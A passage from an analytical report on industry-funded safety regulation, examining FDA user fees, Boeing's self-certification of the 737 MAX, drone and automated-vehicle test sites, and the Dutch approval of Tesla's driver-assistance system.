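It is hard to be sure that speed was the cause. *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski 2008) examined drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002 and found that the more novel ones had more serious adverse events. Novel drugs are also more likely to get a priority review. If a study measures novelty badly, dangers that come from the drug itself will look like effects of a faster review. Olson allowed for novelty, but no simple category can fully measure how little doctors know about a new kind of medicine.

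The evidence on withdrawals is more reassuring. Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2005) found that the proportion of new drugs withdrawn from the market was about the same before and after the 1992 Act, and studies by the FDA and Tufts University reached similar results. But Wolfe (2014), a consumer advocate and doctor writing in The BMJ, cited a newer study that found more black-box warnings and safety withdrawals since the Act. Both results can be true, because the newer study also counted warnings, which are more common than withdrawals, and allowed more years for problems to appear.

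These comparisons cannot separate the effect of the fees from that of the deadlines, the extra staff or anything else that changed after 1992. Extra staff might make reviews safer and so hide some harm caused by the deadlines. Counts of black-box warnings and withdrawals are also an imperfect measure of mistakes, because the FDA itself requires the warnings and influences the withdrawals. An agency that had become reluctant to upset companies might approve more bad drugs and also be slower to act against them, which would keep the number of recorded mistakes low. Olson's counts of adverse reactions are less prone to this problem.

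Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) compared the programme's benefits and harms in the Journal of Public Economics. They estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. As an extreme upper limit on the harm, they attributed to the programme all the damage from drugs that companies submitted in its first ten years and later withdrew for safety reasons, which came to about 56,000 years of life. On these figures, the gains were at least two and a half times the losses.

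The estimate has two main weaknesses. The economists calculated the benefits in money and converted them into years of life, so the result depends on their assumptions about what the drugs were worth to patients. Their upper limit on the harm also covers only drugs that left the market, although drugs that stay on sale with a black-box warning can hurt people. But the harm would have to be several times larger than that limit to outweigh the upper estimate of the gains.

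If Philipson and colleagues are roughly right, any capture of the FDA through the fees is of the weak kind, because the public still gains overall. But they compared the programme with the slow system that came before it. Anyone designing a new system would find it more useful to know whether the same money with looser deadlines would have saved more lives, which this comparison cannot show.

### Proposals to abolish the fees

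In 2025 the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, a presidential commission chaired by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., proposed ending the FDA's user fees. The commission was worried about "corporate capture" and about officials moving between the FDA and the companies it regulates, according to *The Cost of Free* (2025), a National Law Review article by the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson. The firm accepted that these worries might be valid, but objected that the commission had not proposed a clear replacement for the money or estimated how losing it would affect the FDA's work.

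There is a good case for public funding even without proof of capture, because the public relies on the FDA's judgement and an agency funded by taxpayers would not need to negotiate its work plan with the industry. BioCentury's *The case for scrapping user fees* (2025) points out that the fees began as a temporary way to clear a backlog, then became permanent and were extended to medical devices, generic drugs and other products. It argues that taxpayers would ideally fund all of this work.

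Replacing the fees spent on drug review in 2025 with tax money would have cost another $1.36 billion, or about $4 for each American, which is modest by federal standards. But it would have raised the money Congress gave the FDA for salaries and expenses that year by almost 40 per cent. Congress would also have to vote for the money every year, whatever else it wanted to cut. BioCentury concedes that the fees protect the FDA from "a fickle Congress". Tax funding also makes an agency dependent on politicians, as it has with the government's AI testing centre.

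Opponents of abolition mainly fear slower reviews. Womble Bond Dickinson expects that an FDA without the fees would employ fewer reviewers and take longer to approve drugs. It adds that small biotechnology companies would suffer most if the FDA had less time to advise them, because they rely on that advice when designing trials. The firm works with the industry, but its predictions fit what happened before 1992. Delay also harms patients, and on Philipson and colleagues' figures it harms them more than the programme's mistakes did. Abolishing the fees before Congress had securely replaced the money would probably do more damage than keeping them.

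The FDA's speed also depends on whether it can hire enough reviewers. In 2025 it collected about $98 million more in fees than it spent, but its main drug centre had filled only one of the four reviewer posts it had created to deal with a rising workload, and the centre for vaccines and other biological products had added none. More money, whether from taxpayers or companies, would not speed up reviews if the FDA could not recruit reviewers.

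An earlier Trump budget instead called for higher fees, and Citeline's *100% User Fees For US FDA?* asked whether companies should pay the whole cost. Full industry funding would save taxpayers about $400 million a year on drug review at the 2025 level. It would also strengthen the industry's bargaining position, because the FDA would have no public money to fall back on if the renewal talks failed.

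A less drastic reform would keep the fees but end the bargaining over deadlines. Congress could set the fees for longer than five years and decide the review times itself, after hearing from patients, companies and FDA staff on equal terms. The FDA would keep its income, and no single company would gain influence. The industry would still lobby Congress, and the FDA would lose some of the practical knowledge that companies bring to detailed talks about trials and factories, though it could get much of that through ordinary consultation.

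### The renewal due in 2027

The FDA's current authority to collect fees ends on 30 September 2027. The agency published its proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 on 14 August 2026, held a public meeting in September and took comments until 16 October. It must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027 (Akin Gump, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, 2026). After the midterm elections in November, a senior FDA official said the results were unlikely to affect the renewal (RAPS, *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*). The administration has negotiated five more years of fees, although its own commission wanted to end them, so abolition looks unlikely for now.

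The new agreement puts more emphasis on refusals. When the FDA cannot approve an application in its current form, it sends a "complete response letter" listing the problems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that the FDA sends too many of these letters about drugs it eventually approves. Under the agreement, an outside organisation would study first reviews and recommend ways to reduce avoidable refusals. Many such refusals concern faults in a factory, and everyone benefits if the company learns about those faults sooner.

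But refusing an application also protects patients when the deadline arrives and a reviewer still has doubts. If the industry next demanded a target for the share of applications approved at the first attempt, that target would put pressure on the decision itself, which the deadlines do not. Participants in the April meeting asked whether the FDA was aiming for particular percentages, and the minutes record no answer.

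The agreement would also let the FDA extend a review once, by three months, if an inspection finds problems at a factory. Reviewers could then wait for the company's response instead of having to choose between refusing the drug and approving it with the problem unresolved. The extension would not cover doubts about a drug's clinical data, which are closer to the danger that Carpenter and his colleagues investigated.

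## Aircraft certification delegated to the manufacturer

The US drug regulator takes companies' money, but its own staff decide whether a medicine is safe enough to sell. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, delegates much of the equivalent work on aircraft to the manufacturer's own employees. This arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Faulty behaviour by flight-control software contributed to both crashes. Boeing employees checking the aircraft on the FAA's behalf had seen warning signs in that software, but the FAA never heard about them.

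### Who checks the aircraft

An airliner needs two main approvals: a type certificate for the design and an airworthiness certificate confirming that each finished aircraft is safe to operate. A manufacturer's staff can do much of the checking for both under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which the FAA established in 2005 and had fully introduced by 2009.

The FAA authorises a company to set up a unit of its own employees, who judge whether its products meet FAA rules. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this worked at Boeing. The company chose, paid and supervised the unit's members, about 1,500 people, although they had to represent the FAA's interests when they acted for it. The FAA planned to delegate the review of familiar, low-risk designs and keep new or safety-critical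 ones for its own engineers. It remained responsible for the type certificate regardless of who did the checking.

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, but it used to appoint each engineer itself. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, and all dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. Under the newer programme, Boeing's managers and advisers handled most communication between the unit and the FAA. This saved the FAA's experts from answering many separate enquiries, but an engineer with a concern about a design had to convince colleagues at Boeing before the FAA was likely to hear of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing's procedures prevented the free communication of concerns.

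A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that under the old one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood if we didn't maintain the integrity" of the FAA's decisions, and that this check had gone. The individual engineer therefore had less to lose if leniency was discovered, which means a smaller L in the inequality for when leniency is worthwhile. The FAA could still remove people who did the job badly, but it rarely did, and one removal under the old system took more than three years.

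The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers, according to the technical review. There were about 62 unit members for each FAA engineer. The FAA assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme, some of them new engineers with little experience of certifying aircraft. The Transportation Department's inspector general counted 42 staff in the office.

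If the FAA replaced the unit's 1,500 members with government staff, and each cost $200,000 a year, overseeing this one manufacturer would cost $300 million a year. Many of the best candidates would probably come from Boeing. Aviation regulators around the world delegate some of their work because the people who design an aircraft know it better than any visiting inspector.

### How MCAS passed through the system

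The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled close to a stall, when the wings are about to lose lift. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

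In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Several members of Boeing's unit knew about the test but did not tell the FAA because no rule specifically required them to.

One of the main goals of the MAX programme was that pilots of the previous 737 would not need simulator training to fly the new one. MCAS, a new flight-control function, put that goal at risk. In mid-2013 Boeing employees worried that emphasising its novelty could have a "greater certification and training impact", and decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. A member of the unit agreed.

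Boeing later told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and had called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had sometimes done this, and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. But the inspector general found that FAA engineers had not examined MCAS closely, because Boeing had presented it as a modification of speed trim that would rarely activate.

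In April 2015 the FAA delegated several documents on the stabiliser to Boeing's unit, but at first it kept the safety analysis, the one that covered MCAS. That December a member of the unit asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures", meaning failures of the angle-of-attack sensor. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight, and Boeing kept that design. An earlier version of MCAS, which Boeing had fitted to a tanker for the US Air Force, used at least two sensors, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the controls.

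On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign of MCAS that let it activate at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did. Boeing did not update the certification plans. The FAA's test pilots learned of the change because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the offices responsible for pilot training and for overseeing Boeing.

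In June 2016 a Boeing test pilot struggled to control the aircraft when MCAS activated repeatedly, and a unit member questioned whether pilots could cope. One Boeing employee did not think this was a safety issue, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the tail pushing the aircraft strongly in one direction. Boeing concluded that the software did not violate any real requirement and made minor adjustments to it, but nobody told the FAA about the concern.

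Boeing submitted the MAX's stabiliser safety analysis in November 2016. The next month, the FAA accepted it and delegated its approval to Boeing's unit. In January 2017 the FAA rejected a second safety analysis related to MCAS because some of the information needed correcting, but let the unit approve the corrected version. The FAA had delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. It certified the MAX in March 2017.

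On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 false readings from a sensor started the same sequence on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing all 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA drafted a review of how it had certified MCAS. The draft noted gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but found no breach of the rules. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* also concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. Yet the FAA had badly misunderstood MCAS, and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the crash.

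The international experts thought that FAA engineers with full knowledge of MCAS would probably have required an "issue paper", a document that examines an unusual feature in detail. Such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the control surface that pilots use to raise the nose. The certification process produced 88 issue papers on the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS.

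### Evidence of pressure

Boeing surveyed its unit in November 2016, at the height of certification work on the MAX, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived potential "undue pressure", and four-fifths of that group had encountered it more than once. The committee's report also says they had "experienced" such pressure, but the milder wording is the safer reading. The survey also found that 29 per cent were worried about what would happen if they reported undue pressure.

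More than 520 people took the survey, about a third of the 1,500 unit members counted in later reviews. The 39 per cent who reported pressure were therefore roughly 200 people. If no one outside the survey felt pressure, the share for the whole unit would be about 14 per cent. It could also be above 39 per cent if people who feared the consequences of speaking up were less likely to respond.

In their comments, members blamed the pressure on heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their two roles. Government engineers can also face heavy workloads and tight schedules, as the drug regulator's deadlines show, but they would not report to managers whose company needed the approval. The survey measured perceptions of pressure, and the published results do not show whether anyone approved a design they would otherwise have rejected. When members of Congress asked Boeing's chief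 executive about the 39 per cent, he replied that 97 per cent of those surveyed understood how to report pressure.

The FAA's enforcement investigations had already found Boeing employees representing the company's interests when they were supposed to represent the FAA's. In a December 2015 settlement, Boeing paid $12 million for a range of quality and compliance failures and agreed that the unit's two most senior people would not advocate for the company.

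Many people inside the FAA also felt pressure from industry. The agency commissioned a survey of its 7,147 aviation safety staff, which ran from October 2019 to February 2020, and a quarter responded. In the service that certifies aircraft, 56 per cent of respondents thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The survey took place after the crashes, when staff may have been especially critical of their employer.

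FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. The House committee gives two examples, one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables and one about protecting the 787 airliner from lightning. It attributes the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture". These examples come fairly close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because the committee reports that Boeing asked for the decisions and got them. To prove capture, though, the committee would need to show that this happened repeatedly and that the overruled specialists were right about the danger.

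Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and records, and the international experts and the inspector general also described serious failures of communication. The Senate's commerce committee, then under a Republican chairman, also investigated, and its staff reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again (Senate Commerce Committee). The tests were meant to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA was running these tests itself, so taking work back from the manufacturer evidently does not end the manufacturer's influence.

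### The reforms and what followed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers still employ the people who do certification work on the FAA's behalf, but the FAA must now approve those they choose. Managers may not interfere with this work or forbid these employees to speak to FAA staff. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. This rule would have made it much harder for Boeing to justify withholding the 2012 simulator result.

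The law did not immediately fix the FAA's oversight. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported that the DOT Office of Inspector General still saw much work to do in February 2021. The office doubted whether the FAA could reliably spot the next serious problem at Boeing's unit and made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted.

In February 2024, an expert panel required by the 2020 law found that Boeing had reorganised the unit in ways that reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still punish unit members through their pay and layoff rankings.

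A few weeks before the panel reported, a door plug, which covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without refitting the four bolts that held it in place.

The FAA took away Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787, although Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) treats the loss as a response to this accident. The Alaska aircraft left the factory in late 2023, so the FAA issued its certificate. The final check missed the fault even though Boeing's employees were not in charge of it. The cabin lining would have covered the bolts by then, so an inspector would have needed to be there earlier, when workers closed the plug.

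*FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that after the accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 planes a month, and that it had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026. An inspector general's audit found weaknesses in how the FAA identified and resolved production problems at Boeing, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth).

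In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. From 29 September, it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the FAA. The FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and its own, and from 20 July 2026 Boeing could issue the certificates for all new aircraft of both types.

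The alternate weeks were a rough experiment. Aircraft finished in one week should be about as good as those finished in the next, so if Boeing's employees were more lenient, the FAA should have found more faults in its own weeks. The result is encouraging, but the FAA's announcement gives no counts of faults. Boeing also knew about the comparison and badly wanted the power back, so its staff had every reason to be strict. They may become less strict now that the comparison has ended. The FAA could find out by taking over for a few weeks a year without warning, and a regulator could run similar checks on AI companies that test their own models.

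The experiment also tested only whether Boeing had built the aircraft properly. MCAS was a design fault, and every MAX built to that design had it. The FAA has been more directly involved in design work since the crashes. When it approved a smaller version of the aircraft, the MAX-7, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other critical areas. The review had taken almost a decade.

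### How much the conflict of interest explains

Flying in the United States became much safer while manufacturers' employees were doing a large share of the FAA's work. In August 2018, two months before the Lion Air crash, the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers on commercial flights had fallen by 95 per cent in 20 years. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Delegation is compatible with a very good safety record.

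However, that record does not show that Boeing's unit was safe. Both MAX crashes happened abroad, so neither counts in the American figures. Training, maintenance and air traffic control also affect the death rate. Many airliners flying in the 2010s were designed before the ODA programme, when the FAA still appointed its own representatives.

The FAA grounded two models that Boeing had developed under the newer system, the MAX and the 787. It grounded the 787 in 2013 after lithium batteries on two planes produced smoke or fire. Accident investigators found that Boeing had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had missed the omission in its review.

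To judge how much Boeing's employment of the checkers mattered, suppose that someone else had paid them but the rules and the FAA's staffing had stayed the same:

| What went wrong | Would it still have happened? |
|---|---|
| A unit member accepted the plan to present MCAS as part of speed trim | Less likely, because the plan's purpose was to save Boeing work and training costs |
| The FAA did not learn of the slow reaction in the simulator | Possibly, because no rule required anyone to report it |
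| Unit members' questions about the sensor and repeated activation stayed inside Boeing | Less likely, because Boeing's managers would not have stood between the checkers and the FAA |
| FAA test pilots did not tell other offices about the redesign | Yes, because all of these people worked for the FAA |
| The FAA delegated approval of the safety analyses | Probably, because it would still have had too few engineers |
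| The missing door-plug bolts got past the final check | Yes, because the FAA had issued the certificate |

The conflict of interest therefore explains some of the failures better than others. It was strongest in 2013, when Boeing's employees wrote down a commercial reason for playing down the software's novelty and a person acting for the FAA agreed to the plan. It explains the failures of 2015 and 2016 less well, because unit members did ask the right questions then. Their colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the unit members had no easy way to take them further.

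The FAA's loss of expertise also mattered, and delegation contributed to it. The international experts warned that the agency's engineers may not have been involved enough in the MAX to understand and judge it. An agency that delegates most of its technical work gradually loses the people who can do it, and then has to delegate more. Hiring more staff would help only if the agency also gave them enough design work to keep their skills.

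Thin oversight is probably the most important of the other explanations, but it works together with the conflict of interest. With 24 engineers overseeing 1,500 unit members, any one lenient decision had a low chance of discovery (q). The MAX had neither a well-staffed FAA, which might have caught the MCAS problem despite Boeing's incentives, nor checkers with no stake in Boeing's success, who might have reported it despite the FAA's thin staffing.

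The FAA certified the MAX as a new version of an aircraft it first approved in 1967, so some newer safety rules did not apply. After the crashes, the Transportation Department appointed a special committee, and the experts it interviewed agreed that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have brought more rigorous scrutiny. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because the older rules let Boeing leave out modern systems for alerting the crew. If the engineer was right, the rules made the aircraft less safe regardless of how independent the people applying them were.

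The House committee investigated only Boeing's unit, so its evidence doesn't cover how other manufacturers' units behaved. Members of those units have the same basic conflict, because they too work for the company they check. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. If the other units passed on their members' concerns and produced no comparable failures, Boeing's management or the FAA office that oversaw it would deserve more of the blame than delegation itself. The FAA could investigate this by having its own engineers repeat a sample of each unit's decisions and publishing how often they reached a different one.

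## Public-private test sites for drones and automated vehicles

Companies that build drones and automated vehicles often need the public sector to provide somewhere to test machines that could hit people. Cities, states and national governments have built ranges and tracks for this testing, and then need customers to cover the upkeep and justify the investment. These sites are the closest physical counterpart to the European Union's co-funded AI facilities.

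How much a conflict of interest matters at a test site depends on what the site sells. Some sites sell time on a track or in a block of airspace, and the customer keeps the data. These sites don't pass or fail products, so their staff have little opportunity to be lenient. Other sites decide whether a product can be used on public roads, and a lenient decision there puts the public at risk.

### Drone ranges

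In 2012 Congress told the FAA to set up test sites where it could learn how drones might safely share the sky with other aircraft. The FAA chose six sites at the end of 2013 and later added a seventh. Public universities and state agencies ran most of them. Congress provided no dedicated money, so the sites had to rely on state funds and paying customers.

This arrangement gave the FAA a lot of research cheaply, but the agency made little use of it. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, counted about 15,000 test flights since 2015, for purposes ranging from inspecting utilities to carrying passengers. General Aviation News (2020) reported that, as of September 2019, the FAA had no plan for analysing the data.

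FAA officials told the auditors that they were wary of publishing more about the sites, partly because they had to protect customers' proprietary data. Yet all the site representatives and most of the customers the auditors interviewed wanted more information about the research, according to HSToday. Perhaps each company mainly wanted to see the others' results. Still, the FAA's neglect seems to have kept these findings from the public more than pressure from customers did.

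### What Pendleton earns

Pendleton, a small city in eastern Oregon, joined the federal programme in partnership with the University of Alaska Fairbanks. The city's new economic development director, Steve Chrisman, had been looking for a better use for its wartime airport (OPB, 2022). The city and state paid for a new hangar, launch pads and a control centre.

The range grossed only $3,575 in 2016, from two drone operations, one of which Chrisman later admitted was a "publicity stunt", according to East Oregonian's *Airport touts drone range growth* (2020). He expected more than $700,000 for the year to June 2020, although the range had recently lost its two most prominent customers. With an income of $700,000, a customer spending more than $105,000 a year would account for over 15 per cent of the total, the higher of the two thresholds common in auditing.

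The city gains more than fees from the range. The League of Oregon Cities' *Award of Excellence Nomination* credits the range with more than doubling the airport's average annual revenue, creating over 60 well-paid jobs and attracting more than $5.5 million in grants. Oregon also lent the city $1.2 million for the range and promised to forgive $500,000 of it once the range had created 100 jobs, in effect paying the city $5,000 per job regardless of what the tests found. Pendleton reached the 100-job target in August 2020, according to East Oregonian's *Pendleton UAS Range hits new milestones* (2020).

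The range has a mandate to grow as well as customers to satisfy. Chrisman directs both the airport and the city's economic development. The City of Pendleton's *Business Development Services for Pendleton UAS Range* sought a contractor to find new customers, persuade existing ones to fly more often, and raise lease income.

These incentives could affect how strictly staff supervise flights. A manager who grounds a drone with a faulty motor may annoy a company that rents a hangar. But a crash would hurt the city and frighten off other customers. The FAA, which has no stake in the rent, also still regulates the flights. Published accounts of the range include no example of staff allowing an unsafe flight.

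The advertising is a more obvious problem. The Pendleton UAS Range calls itself the country's "leading business-friendly testing and development range" and says that a drone isn't proven until it is "Proven in Pendleton". Flight hours there show only that a company used the range, but an investor might take the slogan as a safety endorsement. If the range wants to advertise its testing as proof, it should publish a pass mark and the names of the drones that fail.

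### Tracks for automated vehicles

The American Center for Mobility (ACM), a Michigan nonprofit, runs a test track for automated vehicles on the site of a former bomber factory. Michigan had committed at least $35 million to it when Gardner Business Media's *Michigan Approves More Funding for Autonomous Vehicle Test Center* appeared. Ford (2017) gave $5 million to become a "Founder-level sponsor", and the car-parts maker Visteon later did the same. AT&T, Toyota and Hyundai were also founder-level sponsors, and ACM had by then raised $108 million, according to Gardner Business Media's *Visteon Joins Michigan’s Advanced Mobility Test Center*. If all five companies gave $5 million each, they supplied 23 per cent of the total.

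The sponsors did not get seats on the founding board of the American Center for Mobility (ACM). DBusiness' *American Center for Mobility Names CEO, Forms Board* reported that its members came from the University of Michigan, a group of the state's business leaders and a local development agency. ACM planned separate advisory boards for the car industry and the local community. In January 2022 it appointed the head of MICHauto, a car-industry group, to its main board. Keeping sponsors off the board prevents any one of them from running the track to its rivals' disadvantage, but it doesn't make the board neutral about the industry, since several members had the job of bringing it to Michigan.

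Sponsors could also gain influence over standards. John Maddox, ACM's first chief executive, described its mission as working with industry and government to speed up voluntary standards for automated vehicles, according to Mcity's *U-M plays key role in new American Center for Mobility*. Ford also expected companies to work on standards at the site. Carmakers know a lot about how their vehicles fail, so a standard written without them would probably be worse. But a company that helps write a standard can press for tests that its own cars will pass, and the standard may last much longer than any contract for track time.

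Fortune (2016) reported that Michigan described the planned ACM site as a centre for "validation" and "certification". In the United States, however, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so ACM has no power to keep a car off the road. Companies that hire a proving ground normally keep their results, and serious test failures can stay private unless another rule requires the company to report them.

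In January 2017 the US Transportation Department designated ACM and nine other sites as official proving grounds for automated vehicles. It expected them to share what they learned about safe testing but did not fund this work. It withdrew the designations in October 2018, arguing that it should not favour particular locations. This ended a federal endorsement that the sites could show to customers and deprived the public of one of the few arrangements for sharing lessons that no customer had paid for.

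In 2017 the British government offered £100 million for a network of testbeds, including private tracks and stretches of public road, provided that industry matched it. The matching requirement protects taxpayers from funding a track that nobody wants to use, as Pendleton's range might have seemed in 2016. But it also gives companies influence over which tests the country can run. A testbed for studying how automated cars respond to people in wheelchairs, for example, would need a company willing to pay half.

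No published study appears to have tested whether sponsorship changed the results at any of these sites. To test this, researchers would need the sites' results, which mostly belong to customers, and a set of similar tests at sites without sponsors. The case for concern therefore rests on the owners' incentives and on how little they publish.

### The Dutch authority that tests and approves

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, both tests and approves vehicles. It runs a test centre at Lelystad, charges carmakers for its assessments, and issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and their components. Its income comes from fees, but Dutch motorists pay many of them, for example to register cars, so no single carmaker provides much of that income.

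On 10 April 2026 RDW approved Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, for use in the Netherlands. The system takes over many driving tasks, and drivers may take their hands off the wheel if they can grab it again immediately. RDW stressed when it announced the decision that the system is not self-driving. The driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible. Tesla has since renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

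The review took more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe with the system. It compared test vehicles with FSD to recent Teslas without it, and its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

### The bill and the emails

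Reuters obtained hundreds of pages of emails, including correspondence with regulators in seven countries, that show how Tesla tried to limit this review. The investigation appears in Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). In November 2024, a Tesla employee told RDW that the company's leaders would "measure the goodwill" of the authority by whether vehicle tests began that month.

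The two sides also argued about money. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, gives the sequence:

1. In April 2025 Tesla objected to RDW's bill of €365,000 for five months of work. It said it would not pay until it received an hour-by-hour account for every employee involved.
2. Tesla also objected to paying for five RDW staff to visit its factory near Berlin.
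3. A week after the complaint about the bill, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority "might adjust or reduce the required effort".
4. Tesla argued that its own test reports should suffice, without an inspector travelling to witness the tests. RDW offered to monitor some of them remotely.

According to Schröder's *Tesla FSD in Europa* (2026), RDW also agreed to tell Tesla about planned tests in advance and to name the safety drivers.

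Some of this is ordinary, since any customer may query a large bill, and an inspector who watches by video may miss nothing. In the inequality for when leniency is profitable, V, the value of the client's future fees, was probably modest. At €73,000 a month, the whole 18-month review would have cost about €1.3 million, which RDW could survive losing. The rise in the chance that the client leaves, p, was probably modest too, because Tesla would have lost months of work by starting again in another country.

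Even so, the exchange is the clearest example so far of how a user fee can affect a safety review. The company complained about the price of testing, and RDW offered to discuss doing less of it. This fits the expectation that dependence on fees affects which tests are run more than it leads to false results. The emails don't show that RDW dropped a test that would have exposed a fault, or that it would have been stricter if taxpayers had paid. RDW might also have made the offer because it wanted to be helpful, or to be the first authority to approve a famous product.

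Five experts on regulating automated vehicles read the exchanges for Reuters, and the Dutch staff's conciliatory tone raised concerns among them about RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that such contact is routine and that its assessments remain independent and thorough.

### What outsiders can check

RDW has not published its test data because Tesla considers them commercially sensitive. Tesla asked the Dutch to promise that its data would never become public, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* (2026). Secrecy may be reasonable for Tesla's software, but it is harder to justify for how often testers had to take the wheel.

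The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, sent RDW nine questions within a week of the approval. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asked for evidence that the system adds safety beyond the automatic braking and lane-keeping that EU law already requires. It also asked how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers stop paying attention after months of use, which a short test with professional drivers would miss.

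In April RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June its wording was "at least as safe as". The second claim is weaker, though RDW may only have been tidying its language. Outsiders have no data to check either claim.

Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that Tesla's own European study covered too few miles with FSD to compare crash rates. The study measured events such as hard braking and honking instead of crashes, and compared Tesla's professional drivers with ordinary owners. RDW said that it did not rely on Tesla's published statistics. However, its own comparison also used test vehicles, so the results may also depend on who was driving.

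RDW's stronger defence is the system's record since then. By mid-June nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That is reassuring about frequent, obvious faults, but the distance is too short to measure the risk of death. Dutch roads have about five deaths per billion kilometres driven, so 24 million kilometres of ordinary driving would produce about 0.12 deaths. Even a system several times more dangerous than an average driver would probably have killed nobody. RDW has at least asked Tesla to report monthly instead of annually, which should reveal problems sooner.

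In November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the margin by which the system can exceed the speed limit from 50 per cent to 10 per cent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Where the limit is 50 kilometres an hour, the margin fell from 25 kilometres an hour to 5. It is hard to see what safety evidence could have supported the original figure. Tesla asked for the cut a few weeks before a possible EU vote, so the need to persuade other countries may have led to a reduction that the Dutch review had not produced.

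The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to reopen the approval, according to DutchNews.nl's *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*. RDW is now seeking EU-wide approval on Tesla's behalf, which gives it a further interest because a rejection would embarrass the authority as well as the company.

### Choosing an approval authority

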